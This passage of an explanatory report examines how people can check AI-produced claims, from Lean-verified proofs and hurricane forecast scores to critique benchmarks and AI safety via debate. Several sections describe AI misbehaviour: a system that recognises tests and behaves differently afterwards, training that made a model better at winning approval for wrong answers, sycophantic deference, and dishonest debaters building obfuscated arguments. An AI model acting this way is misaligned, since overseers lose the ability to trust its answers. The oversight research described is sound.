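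Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, had raised a related objection a week earlier, in response to OpenAI's October papers. In his essay *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, he writes that he believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". Mathematicians usually come to believe a theorem by trying to doubt it. Someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points, for example, soon sees why it can't happen, but a certificate from Lean doesn't show them why a theorem is true.

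But anyone can repeat a Lean check, unlike the judgments of most authorities. Rubinstein published the scripts for the Waterloo checks, and a sceptic with enough skill could write a new checker. Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection. Friedman is still right that a person who reruns the check has to trust the computer for each step and doesn't learn why the theorem holds.

The same argument arose over the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and checked them using more than a thousand hours of computer time. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof in the traditional sense must be surveyable, meaning that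 a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end. By that standard, anyone who accepted the theorem was either changing the meaning of "proof" or relying partly on a kind of experiment.

Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who so admire a genius named Simon that they accept "Simon says" as a step in their proofs. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have much better grounds for trusting the computer. The philosopher Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying an argument is how people find out whether it is a proof, but does not affect whether it is one. In his view, a computer gives people another way to find out.

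Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, which removed most doubts about the original programs. The thousands of cases were still just as hard to survey, but mathematicians had always been able to read Appel and Haken's explanation of why checking them was enough. When Alpöge's proof came out, nobody could give a comparable account of its main argument.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede extend Tymoczko's side of the argument by saying that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. Mathematicians may rely on one another in practice, but any of them could in principle check the reasoning in an intelligible proof for themselves. Such a proof also contains ideas that other people can use. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding also matters in practice because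 people who lack it often cannot work out which question they need answered.

But intelligible proofs are not always more reliable. On the day Alpöge's proof appeared, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that within about eight hours people using AI models had reported problems in the proof. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians make mistakes, and their argument for intelligibility is strongest when it concerns what a proof can teach.

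People can also make an unreadable proof readable. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated guide, already explains the general route. A difficult argument first puts an upper limit on certain sums over primes. Standard analysis then shows that a zero with real part greater than ½ would break that limit, and the symmetry of the zeta function rules out zeros on the other side. Rubinstein's 265-page draft explanation, written with AI help, reduces the difficult argument to thirteen assumptions but does not prove any of them outright, so readers still have to rely on Lean for those.

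### Who does the explaining

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao argues that, besides being proved, a result needs other mathematicians to understand it and build it into their own work. He calls this "digestion". Journal editors and referees do much of it, mostly unpaid and with less prestige than the people who find proofs. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao listed three AI-assisted results that came out on 20 November by how digested they were, and the Riemann proof came last.

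If digesting proofs is essential and people get little credit for it, an obvious remedy is to reward it more. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this and withdrew the idea within hours. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) recounts that he decided mathematicians have good ways of agreeing on whether someone has proved a theorem but few ways of agreeing on who has improved understanding. To get around this problem, *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) suggests that a group that digests an AI-generated proof publish the result as an ordinary paper and acknowledge where the discovery came from. Referees could then judge whether the explanation is clear and which ideas are new.

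Without waiting for a reward, three mathematicians proposed a public collaboration on a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis three days after the certification, according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026).

### Proofs about software

Programmers can use the same methods to prove that software behaves as intended. This used to take so much expert work that few projects attempted it. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. AI can now do much of that work, as Claude did when it wrote con-leche and its proof.

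Each proof guarantees only the property in its formal statement. Con-leche's proof establishes that Con-leche never accepts a false theorem, but not that it can check every true one, so older copies did not violate the guarantee when they gave no verdict on the Riemann proof. A guarantee can also be limited to certain inputs. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size does not cover larger inputs, and it does not rule out wrong results on inputs of any size.

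Writing down everything a program should do is harder than it sounds. Suppose a programmer asks for a proof that a sorting program always returns its list in ascending order. A program that throws the list away and returns an empty one satisfies that requirement, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A proof checker cannot catch this omission, because the proof of the first requirement is valid.

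### Claims with no formal statement

Most claims outside mathematics and software are never stated formally, though some medical rules come close. A programmer could write the American Diabetes Association's A1C rule in Lean and prove that a patient with readings of 7.0% and 6.8% meets it. The proof would be trivial, and Lean's kernel could not check whether the laboratory had measured the blood correctly or whether anaemia had distorted the result, so someone would still have to examine the patient and the equipment.

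With policy, people disagree about more of the premises. To prove that a higher minimum wage would reduce poverty, an economist would have to define poverty and write a model of how employers respond to higher wages. Lean could then confirm that the conclusion follows from the model. But economists who reject the conclusion usually reject the model, and they would need evidence about real employers to settle whether the model is right.

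Moral claims raise a further problem because people may disagree about what a central term means. An AI system could state a moral principle as an axiom, define "harm" precisely and prove that a certain act is wrong. Someone who thinks the definition leaves out a kind of harm would have no reason to accept the conclusion, even if every checker approved the proof. A formal argument might show each side exactly which premise the other rejects, but the kernel does not check whether the axioms are true.

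## Testing a claim by its outcomes, and trusting what was not tested

Anyone can check a five-day hurricane forecast by waiting to see where the hurricane goes, even though a proof checker such as Lean cannot check it. Forecasts, games and experiments have outcomes that people can compare with an AI system's predictions, even if nobody understands how the system made those predictions. When a system has a good record on such claims, people are also tempted to trust its untested claims, which is only sometimes justified.

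### Two seasons of hurricane forecasts

Conventional hurricane models mostly solve equations for how the atmosphere moves. Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from historical records instead. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, says such models find patterns "that a person could not extract on their own" (Michigan Public, 2025). A meteorologist therefore can't check a forecast by following the model's reasoning.

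In June, Google DeepMind (2025) published tests in which its storm-forecasting model did well against leading conventional ones. Kate Musgrave's team at Colorado State University also evaluated the model and found it at least comparable to the best in use, but Musgrave wanted to confirm this with live forecasts in the coming season. Developers can adjust a model, even unintentionally, to fit storms whose paths they already know, but not storms that haven't formed yet.

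*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) applies the National Hurricane Center's fixed procedure for scoring forecasts to the 2025 season. Every six hours during a storm, the centre forecasts the storm's position at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, staff reconstruct the storm's actual path and measure how far each forecast was from it. They compare models only on forecasts for the same storms at the same times, because otherwise a model could look accurate if it made no forecasts in the difficult cases.

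The table gives average errors in nautical miles for the Atlantic. The baseline is a simple formula that uses the storm's current motion and the typical behaviour of past storms, and ignores the state of the atmosphere.

| Hours ahead | Baseline | Official forecast | DeepMind's model | Forecasts compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 88.8 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 170 |
| 72 | 293.5 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 103 |
| 120 | 428.8 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 59 |

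The centre defines a forecast's skill as the percentage by which its error is smaller than the baseline's. At 72 hours, the skill of DeepMind's model was (293.5 − 66.5) / 293.5, or 77%, compared with 72% for the official forecast. At five days, the official forecast was slightly better in the Atlantic, but in the eastern Pacific the model's average error was 87.3 nautical miles, compared with 111.9 for the official forecast. The model's wind speed predictions were roughly as good as the official ones in the Atlantic and worse at every lead time in the eastern Pacific.

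These figures don't compare AI with unaided people, because the centre's forecasters began using AI models in their work in the 2025 season. The 59 five-day forecasts also provide less evidence than 59 independent forecasts would, because they came from a few storms, and two forecasts of the same storm made six hours apart tend to have similar errors.

A second season of results helps with that. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports Franklin's figures for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined, up to 6 September 2026. DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% more accurate than the official ones, and its wind speed forecasts were about as accurate. The Atlantic alone would have been a weak test, since NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists only ten named storms there all year, of which only Isaias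 became a hurricane.

According to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, conventional models at first forecast that Isaias would hit southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle. One such success proves little, because a poor model will occasionally be right when better ones are wrong. The averages over two seasons are much stronger evidence, and other people can now add to them because Google DeepMind announced in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) that it was releasing the model openly.

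A score covers only what somebody chose to measure. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecasts jumped back and forth from one run to the next. The centre's forecasters change their forecasts gradually, even though this makes them somewhat less accurate, because officials can't order and cancel an evacuation every six hours. Franklin thought the official forecast also settled on Lowell's true track sooner.

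### Where there is something to win

Matches between chess programs can show how strong they are, but Manheim argues that without such competition, people will probably not notice when AI systems far surpass them. Even in chess, Manheim points out, a grandmaster who lost to a program couldn't necessarily tell whether it was slightly or overwhelmingly better. Matches between programs showed that they pulled far ahead of the best human players only about a decade after IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion in 1997.

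Manheim's condition is too narrow, because hurricane forecasting has no opponent and people could still tell from the scores that a model often beats the experts. For such a comparison, a field needs an outcome that people can observe and a scale on which a system can keep improving after it has passed the experts. Track error qualifies because it can fall far below the official forecast's 81 nautical miles before it reaches zero.

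Many tests lack that room. If the best students and an AI system all get full marks in a mathematics contest, the marks don't show how much better the system is. Manheim gives driving as another example. Crash counts show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, but the cars have to obey the speed limit, so nobody finds out whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds.

In medicine, the outcome that would test a claim may never occur. Suppose an AI system recommends a drug that doctors consider wrong for the patient. If they refuse to prescribe it, they never learn whether it would have worked, and they record the recommendation as a mistake. A trial could settle the question by assigning some patients at random to the system's treatment, but whoever approved the trial would be allowing patients to receive a drug that their doctors advise against, and would want a reason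 to trust the system before seeing the outcome.

### When a result needs interpreting

Checking most research results takes more scientific judgement than checking where a hurricane went ashore. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) describes an AI system that takes a dataset and a research goal, works for up to 12 hours and writes reports on what it found. In an average run it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers, far more than a scientist could retrace to check the result.

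Edison Scientific, the company that developed Kosmos, asked outside scientists to judge 102 statements from three of the reports. The scientists didn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had relied on. They marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support in the literature, and as refuted if they got a different result. They marked as supported 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis, 82.1% of those based on published papers, and only 57.9% of those that interpreted the two together.

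Those percentages correspond to 47 of 55 statements, 23 of 28, and 11 of 19. With only 19 interpretations, the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The developers also chose which reports to test. A "refuted" interpretation doesn't always mean Kosmos was wrong, because scientists who agree on an analysis can still disagree about its meaning.

In one run, Kosmos analyzed data on chemicals in the brains of mice whose body temperature had dropped. Its estimates of how the 15 leading chemicals had changed were almost identical to those in an analysis that researchers had not yet published. Kosmos also concluded that the brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, as the researchers had suggested, and not making new ones. But the data recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one moment. Ruling out new production would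 require tracking the chemicals over time, and Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the conclusion is not definitive.

Overall, 79.4% of the statements held up. A reader who applied that average to every sentence would trust the interpretations too much, and interpretations are usually what people want from a scientific report.

Experimental results still have to be interpreted. In November 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced that they had used A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, to try to make 58 inorganic compounds that computers had predicted. Chemistry World reports that A-Lab appeared to make 41 of them in 17 days, all supposedly new. The evidence was mostly X-ray diffraction, in which the pattern of scattered X-rays shows how a crystal's atoms are arranged. A-Lab's software interpreted these patterns, so the same system was used both to make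 the materials and to check whether the synthesis had worked.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon noticed serious problems with the analysis, and Leslie Schoop of Princeton offered to help examine it in full. Chemistry in Australia quotes their team's conclusion that "no new materials have been discovered in that work". One fault was that the predictions gave every element its own positions in the crystal. In real crystals, different elements often share positions, so a supposedly new compound can turn out to be a disordered version of one chemists already know.

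Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, defended the project but conceded that a human could do a better analysis of the X-ray data, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. *Nature* published a correction by the team in 2026. Briefly's *Author correction*, which summarises it, reports that people reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, leaving four inconclusive. The team also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction system, not necessarily to science. Most of A-Lab's claims to have made its target compounds therefore held up, but its claim of discovery did not hold up in its original sense.

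The dispute lasted more than two years, but chemists had what they needed to pursue it. They could obtain the data, they agreed on what a diffraction pattern can show, and they had databases of known crystals. A-Lab had worked faster than chemists usually do, but they knew how to judge the kind of claim it made.

### From 300 tested answers to the rest

People rarely have time to test every answer a system gives, so they test some and decide whether to trust the rest. Suppose a company checks 300 answers and finds no errors. If the system's true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is approximately 3/*n*, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/300, or 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

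For 300 answers, the limit on the error rate is 3/300, or 1%. A system with an error rate of exactly 1% would get through 300 checks without an error only 4.9% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. If the system then answers a million questions, up to about 10,000 wrong answers would still be consistent with its perfect score on the test. To lower the limit to one error in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 checks without an error.

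The rule also holds only if the company picked the 300 answers at random from all the answers it wants to trust. If each check takes a specialist a week, the company can still choose a few answers at random and pay for the checks. But it can't sample answers that nobody can check. Suppose these make up a tenth of the total and 40% of them are wrong, roughly the failure rate of Kosmos's interpretations. Then at least 4% of all the answers are wrong, and no number of checks on the other nine tenths would reveal those errors.

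Hurricane forecasting shows how skill at one task may not carry over to another. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has an AI model that predicted storm tracks very well in 2025, at a level Local 10 compares with DeepMind's. But its forecasts of storm strength were worse than assuming that each storm would behave like an average one. Scoring only the tracks would not have revealed this. The centre's developers knew about the fault because people also measure wind speeds, and in August 2026 they introduced a correction that cut the error by two thirds in tests on the 2025 storms. Researchers take a similar risk when they test an automatic checker on solved problems and then rely on it for unsolved ones.

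The rule fails even more badly if a system behaves differently where people can check it, which can happen without any intent to deceive. When developers reward only the answers they can grade, training pushes the system to get those right and puts no comparable pressure on the rest. A system that could also recognise a test could answer 300 test questions correctly and then behave differently afterwards. The company can guard against this by checking ordinary answers, chosen after the system has given them, so that the system can't tell in advance which ones will be checked. But this safeguard fails when the question itself makes clear that nobody can check the answer, as a question about what a whale means by a call might.

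### Planting known errors

A clean result also depends on whether the checker would have noticed an error. If a checker catches a fraction *c* of errors, finding none in *n* answers puts the error rate below about 3/(*n* × *c*). With 300 answers and a checker who misses half the errors, the limit is 2% instead of 1%. To estimate *c*, someone can plant errors and see what fraction the checker finds, much as Amazon's researchers did with their hidden claims.

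Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, proposes testing AI systems that evaluate scientific work the same way, much as a laboratory balance is tested on a known weight. In a small pilot, Lavinda gave the free version of ChatGPT a set of laboratory results for making adipic acid, a common exercise for chemistry students. One version of the results was correct, and five others each had a planted error. Lavinda asked ChatGPT to calculate the yield and write a brief evaluation.

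ChatGPT caught three of the five errors. One of the two it missed changed the amount of starting material from 2.75 millilitres to 2.75 litres, a thousand times too much for a teaching laboratory. ChatGPT accepted the figure, worked out that another ingredient must have run out first, reported a plausible yield of 51.2% and praised the product's purity. When Lavinda then wrote that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong with the results, ChatGPT found both errors it had missed. But after correcting the litres to millilitres, it still gave the yield as 51.2%, when the right figure was about 55.5%.

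The correct version served as a control. Without it, an evaluator that objected to everything would appear perfect, because it would catch every planted error. All six replies about the teaching assistant, including the one about the correct results, began by saying that the assistant might well be right. When the results were correct, ChatGPT kept its correct calculation but raised some speculative doubts.

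Five errors in a single exercise, with one attempt at each and one person judging the replies, can't establish how often ChatGPT catches mistakes. Catching three out of five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Combined with 300 clean answers, that would put the upper limit on the error rate anywhere from about 1% to 7%. A larger test would narrow the range, but only for errors like the planted ones. Whoever plants an error also has to know that it is one. Lavinda knew how much liquid students use, but nobody can write this kind of test in a field where correct claims can't be told from wrong ones.

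### What a novice can learn about an expert

People also accept many claims they have never tested, because they trust whoever tested them. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the whole experiment alone, and some would not have known how others had arrived at their part of the result. Hardwig argued that a person can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, as long as they have good reason to think somebody else does. In such cases, deferring would be more rational than insisting on working everything out alone.

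Hardwig's physicists could each explain their own part to someone with the right training, but there may be nobody who can explain a particular forecast from DeepMind's model in that way. Forecasters who rely on the model instead have good evidence that its forecasts are usually accurate. That evidence can be enough to act on, but it matters much more when nobody can explain the forecast.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a novice listening to two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice could consider: the arguments each expert makes, whether other experts agree, how people qualified to judge experts rate them, whether they have interests or biases, and how often they have been right before. All five are available for AI systems, but some are much weaker evidence than they are for people.

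A novice usually can't judge an expert's premises, but Goldman thought the novice could still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other has no reply, that is some reason to believe the first. But an AI system can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection, whether or not it is right, and the model that Wen and colleagues trained became better at winning approval for wrong answers. Lay graders who defer to a chatbot after a long conversation may have learned little except that it always has an answer.

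Goldman warned that a hundred followers who repeat whatever their leader believes provide no more evidence than the leader alone. Copies of one AI model are an extreme case of this, and different models may share mistakes because they learned from the same texts. Suppose three systems are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on one question in a thousand. If they have learned the same mistakes, all three will be wrong on one question in ten. A novice who sees three matching answers can't tell whether the systems' errors are independent.

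Appraisals of people include degrees and professional licences, which work because someone who passes a medical exam can usually do many things the exam didn't test. AI systems have benchmark scores instead. Benchmark answer keys can contain errors, but the larger problem is that an AI system's abilities can be much more uneven than a person's. For example, a system can be one of the world's best at forecasting storm tracks and still do worse than an average of past storms at forecasting strength, which few people would expect. An appraisal such as the National Hurricane Center's is more useful because it gives a separate score for each task.

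**Interests.** A company that sells an AI system has an interest in the system's reputation. Edison Scientific, for example, ran the evaluation of its own system, Kosmos, though it deserves credit for reporting the poor result for interpretations. An AI system has no financial interest, but training can bias it towards whatever its developers rewarded, including answers that please people. A novice can learn about a company's finances more easily than about how it trained its system.

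Goldman had particular hopes for checking an expert's track record. Suppose an astronomer predicts an eclipse on a certain date many years from now. A novice can't judge the prediction when the astronomer makes it, but anyone can look up on that date and see whether it was right. A novice who sees enough such predictions succeed has a reason to trust the astronomer's other claims about the sky. AI systems can build up longer records than any person, because people can give them thousands of questions in an afternoon. But companies often replace their models, and one version's record may not hold for the next version with the same name. A track record also includes only claims that somebody was able to check.

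A good track record therefore supports trust best when the new claims are of the same kind as the old ones and come from the same system. Hurricane track forecasts nearly always meet both conditions. But an AI system's good record in chemistry gives very little reason to trust its view on ethics.

### A discovery whose method is secret

In December 2026 the public had to take an important AI discovery almost entirely on trust. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some current cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", although one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to newer methods faster. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two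 companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret because publishing them could help attackers.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had meanwhile given its own confirmation. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC has specialists who can judge such a claim, and outsiders cannot see the evidence, so this is close to the situation Hardwig described.

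The agencies' agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Whitehouse said that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and the public doesn't know whether British cryptographers repeated the analysis or only reviewed it. The agencies also had an interest in the claim being believed, since they were already pressing organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Whitehouse used the discovery to argue that the NCSC's deadlines were not optional. AI companies also benefit from a reputation for powerful models.

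However, an agency that vouched for a false discovery would damage its own credibility, and other governments' cryptographers would have strong reason to look for the mistake. Both companies are also acting as if the problem is real, and have moved up the switch of their own systems to the newer methods from several years away to the first half of 2027. Together, these facts are good evidence that the weaknesses exist.

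It is much poorer evidence about how serious the weaknesses are. If the companies could already break a cipher in practice, they could prove it without revealing their method by solving a challenge set by a sceptic, just as anyone can check the factors of RSA-896 without knowing how Weis found them. But a solution would reveal which cipher was vulnerable, and a weakness that only makes an attack somewhat easier might not be enough to solve the challenge.

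How much the withheld details matter depends on the decision. Whitehouse advised the public not to worry about their bank accounts, and said that people whose devices update automatically would get the newer protection without doing anything. They can follow that advice without knowing the details. A bank deciding which systems to replace first would want to know which algorithms are weak, but Whitehouse declined to say.

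## Checking one disputed point at a time

A person who can't judge a whole answer can sometimes judge a single objection to it. For example, a reader could reject the impossible negative ratio in the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam without following the whole calculation or knowing the right answer.

A witness of error is a specific objection that shows an answer is wrong and that others can check by looking at a small part of the answer. Examples include a counterexample to a general claim and an input that makes a computer program fail. In several methods based on this idea, AI models search a long answer for mistakes, and people decide only whether an alleged mistake is real.

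### An exam that AI models set for one another

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one of these methods for the "post-comprehension regime", in which ordinary benchmarks can no longer measure progress in the best models. In this regime, people can't do at least one of four things: reliably write questions that are hard enough, confirm the correct answers even when a model proposes them, evaluate whole answers, or tell a hard question from an ambiguous or defective one. The faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam are an early sign of the fourth problem.

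The method needs what Marro and colleagues call a witness-admitting domain, a field in which wrong answers have witnesses, meaning evidence of error that someone can check from a short excerpt. They chose mathematics. A verifier with limited time examines each alleged error and upholds it, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. The verifier must never uphold a false allegation. If that requirement holds, an upheld allegation shows that the answer is wrong.

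An answer counts as "critique-resilient" if no critic refutes it. This means only that these critics found no error that this verifier could confirm within the budget, and a better critic might still find one.

Critics can also object that the question is defective, or that an answer leaves out too much for anyone to check it in reasonable time. An answer that loses for leaving out too much may still be correct.

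The exam has two stages. In the first, a model writes a question and answers it, and every other model may challenge the question or the answer. One upheld objection removes the question, so a model can't win by writing an unanswerable question. In the second stage, another model answers, and the question's author either accepts the answer or alleges a specific error. The two models may debate the allegation for up to five turns each, and then all the other models vote on it. A unanimous vote decides the allegation. Otherwise a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science reviews the allegation, the evidence and the debate. If that person can't decide, the researchers drop the case.

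One case that reached a person concerned two measures of the size of an operator, which is roughly an infinite matrix. The first measure is the square root of a sum of squares, and the second is a sum of absolute values. For the numbers 3 and 4, the first gives 5 and the second gives 7. The answering model had called the first measure by the second's name, and it conceded the mistake when its critic pointed it out. All the AI judges upheld the criticism except GPT-3.5, which voted for the answering model even though it explained that the criticism was valid.

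### From verdicts to rankings

Each completed attempt is a win for either the answerer or the question's author. Marro and colleagues turn these results into rankings with the formula

Pr(answerer wins) = σ(β − α − δ).

Here β is the strength of the answering model, and α is the strength of the question's author, which covers both how hard its questions are and how well it spots errors. The term δ is how much harder this question is than that author's usual ones. The function σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability.

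Suppose β is 2, α is 0.5 and δ is 0.5. The answerer's chance of winning is σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%. On an easier question by the same author, with δ at −0.5, that chance would be σ(2), or 88%. Only the differences matter, so the researchers set the average β to zero.

The results can't separate the author's two skills, so a single number has to cover both. An answer may survive criticism because the question was easy or because the critic missed an error, and the record looks the same in both cases.

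Eight models took part, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics and tried to answer the others' questions, for a total of 2,464 attempts. Answerers won 1,226 of the 1,897 attempts on questions that had passed the first stage. The ranking of answerers was close to the models' ranking on three mathematics competitions, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order. Scores fitted to some of the questions predicted 92% of the results on the others, compared with 65% for a simple guess based on how often answerers win.

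In 1,201 of the 1,226 wins, the question's author had accepted the answer, so nearly every winning answer had faced one critic and no judge. To estimate how many wrong answers got through, Marro and colleagues looked for contradictions between surviving answers to the same question, since at least one answer in a contradictory pair must be wrong. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, found a contradiction in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% among the four strongest models. But two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other, so the true number of surviving errors could be higher.

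### When weaker models replaced the human judges

Models may eventually be so far ahead of people that even a single disputed step is hard to judge. Marro and colleagues couldn't test this directly, so they replaced the human judges with weak models. The new rankings were nearly the same as the old ones, with correlations of 0.98 to 1.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people judged only 44 allegations about answers among 1,897 attempts. Even reversing all 44 verdicts could barely have changed the rankings.

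The researchers also report that GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly, as graded by GPT-5.4, but that GPT-5.4 agreed with GPT-3.5's verdicts on 95% of critiques. This fits the idea that judging an error is easier than avoiding one. However, the unanimous panels upheld 566 allegations and rejected only 10, so a judge who upheld every allegation without reading it would have matched them 98% of the time. The method depends on judges rejecting false allegations, and the experiment contained very few false allegations to test whether they do.

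### Making every assumption visible

Critics can find mistakes more easily if an answer states its assumptions. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a system that rewrites an AI model's informal solution as a series of states. Each state lists what the solver has established and what it still has to find. Every change from one state to the next needs a justification, which can be a known result, a computation or a fact given in the question. AI judges check each change separately. The solution stays in ordinary language, so nobody has to write a formal proof.

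Suppose a solver divides both sides of *x*² = 3*x* by *x* and gets *x* = 3. This step is valid only if *x* isn't 0, but 0 is also a solution. A reader could easily miss this in a page of prose. In Theoria, the solver has to add "*x* is not 0" to the list before using it, and a judge can then ask where it came from.

Saldivar and Slivinski planted errors in 95 solutions. The step-by-step judges caught 94.7% of them, compared with 83.2% for AI judges that read each solution as a whole. The advantage was largest for hidden assumptions (90.6% against 62.5%) and smaller for invented citations. The two approaches did equally well on arithmetic mistakes and misused theorems, as the researchers' analysis had predicted, because those errors are already visible in ordinary prose.

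On 185 questions from a vetted version of Humanity's Last Exam, Theoria approved 105 answers, of which 96 were correct and nine were wrong despite passing every check. Judges who read whole solutions were about as accurate when they approved a similar number, though they made mistakes on different questions. Theoria mainly adds a record in which a person can challenge any step.

Some errors don't show up in that record. If the system reads "at most" as "at least" at the start, every later step may still be valid. A word's meaning can also change over several steps, even if no single step looks wrong.

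### How a debate narrows the dispute

In *Theoria*, the judges have to go through every step. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes checking far fewer by training two AI systems to argue against each other in short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the person doesn't have to search for them.

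*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing through it. The second points to one step that relies on a library (a collection of ready-made code) and claims that the library behaves differently. The first cites the documentation, and the second replies that the documentation describes another version. The judge then only has to check which version is installed.

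This can save a lot of work. Suppose a board game lasts 20 turns and players have ten possible moves at each turn. Someone checking by hand whether the first player can force a win might have to consider 10²⁰ games. In a debate, one system plays the moves it considers winning, the other plays its best replies, and the judge watches only that game. If both play perfectly, the result shows whether the claim was true.

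Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. With perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Later work extended the result to a larger class by letting each debater question a copy of its opponent that doesn't know what was said later in the debate, which makes it harder for a debater to change its story partway through.

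The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit of *s* logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log(*s*) + 3 bits of the transcript, or about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates.

The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the best move. Real systems can't always find it, and they may detect that an argument is false without being able to find the mistake. All these results also assume that the judge answers the final small question correctly.

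### A false argument in which nobody can find the error

The assumption about unlimited computing power caused trouble in practice. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that in debates between people, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that the opponent had no way to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number whose two prime factors nobody has found. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater says it is prime anyway. A number that isn't prime must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the dishonest debater divides the candidates up to the square root into, say, 1,000 ranges and claims separately that each one contains no factor.

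Exactly one of those claims is false. The honest debater knows this but can't tell which one without making progress on factoring the number. A random challenge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the false claim. If it does, the dishonest debater splits that range into 1,000 smaller ones, and the chance that a second random challenge also hits the false claim brings the overall odds to one in a million.

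The judge can't side with a debater just for saying there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Checking a few steps is unlikely to show the judge which argument is false, because almost every step in a false argument can be correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring large numbers. They worried more about the physics problems they had been using, such as those about icebergs and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every one of these problems that would look like an honest argument.

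Someone can defend an answer by choosing a plausible smaller claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They argue that this claim supports the answer, then defend the claim in the same way. After many rounds, they are either defending something true or have gathered enough false claims to support almost anything.

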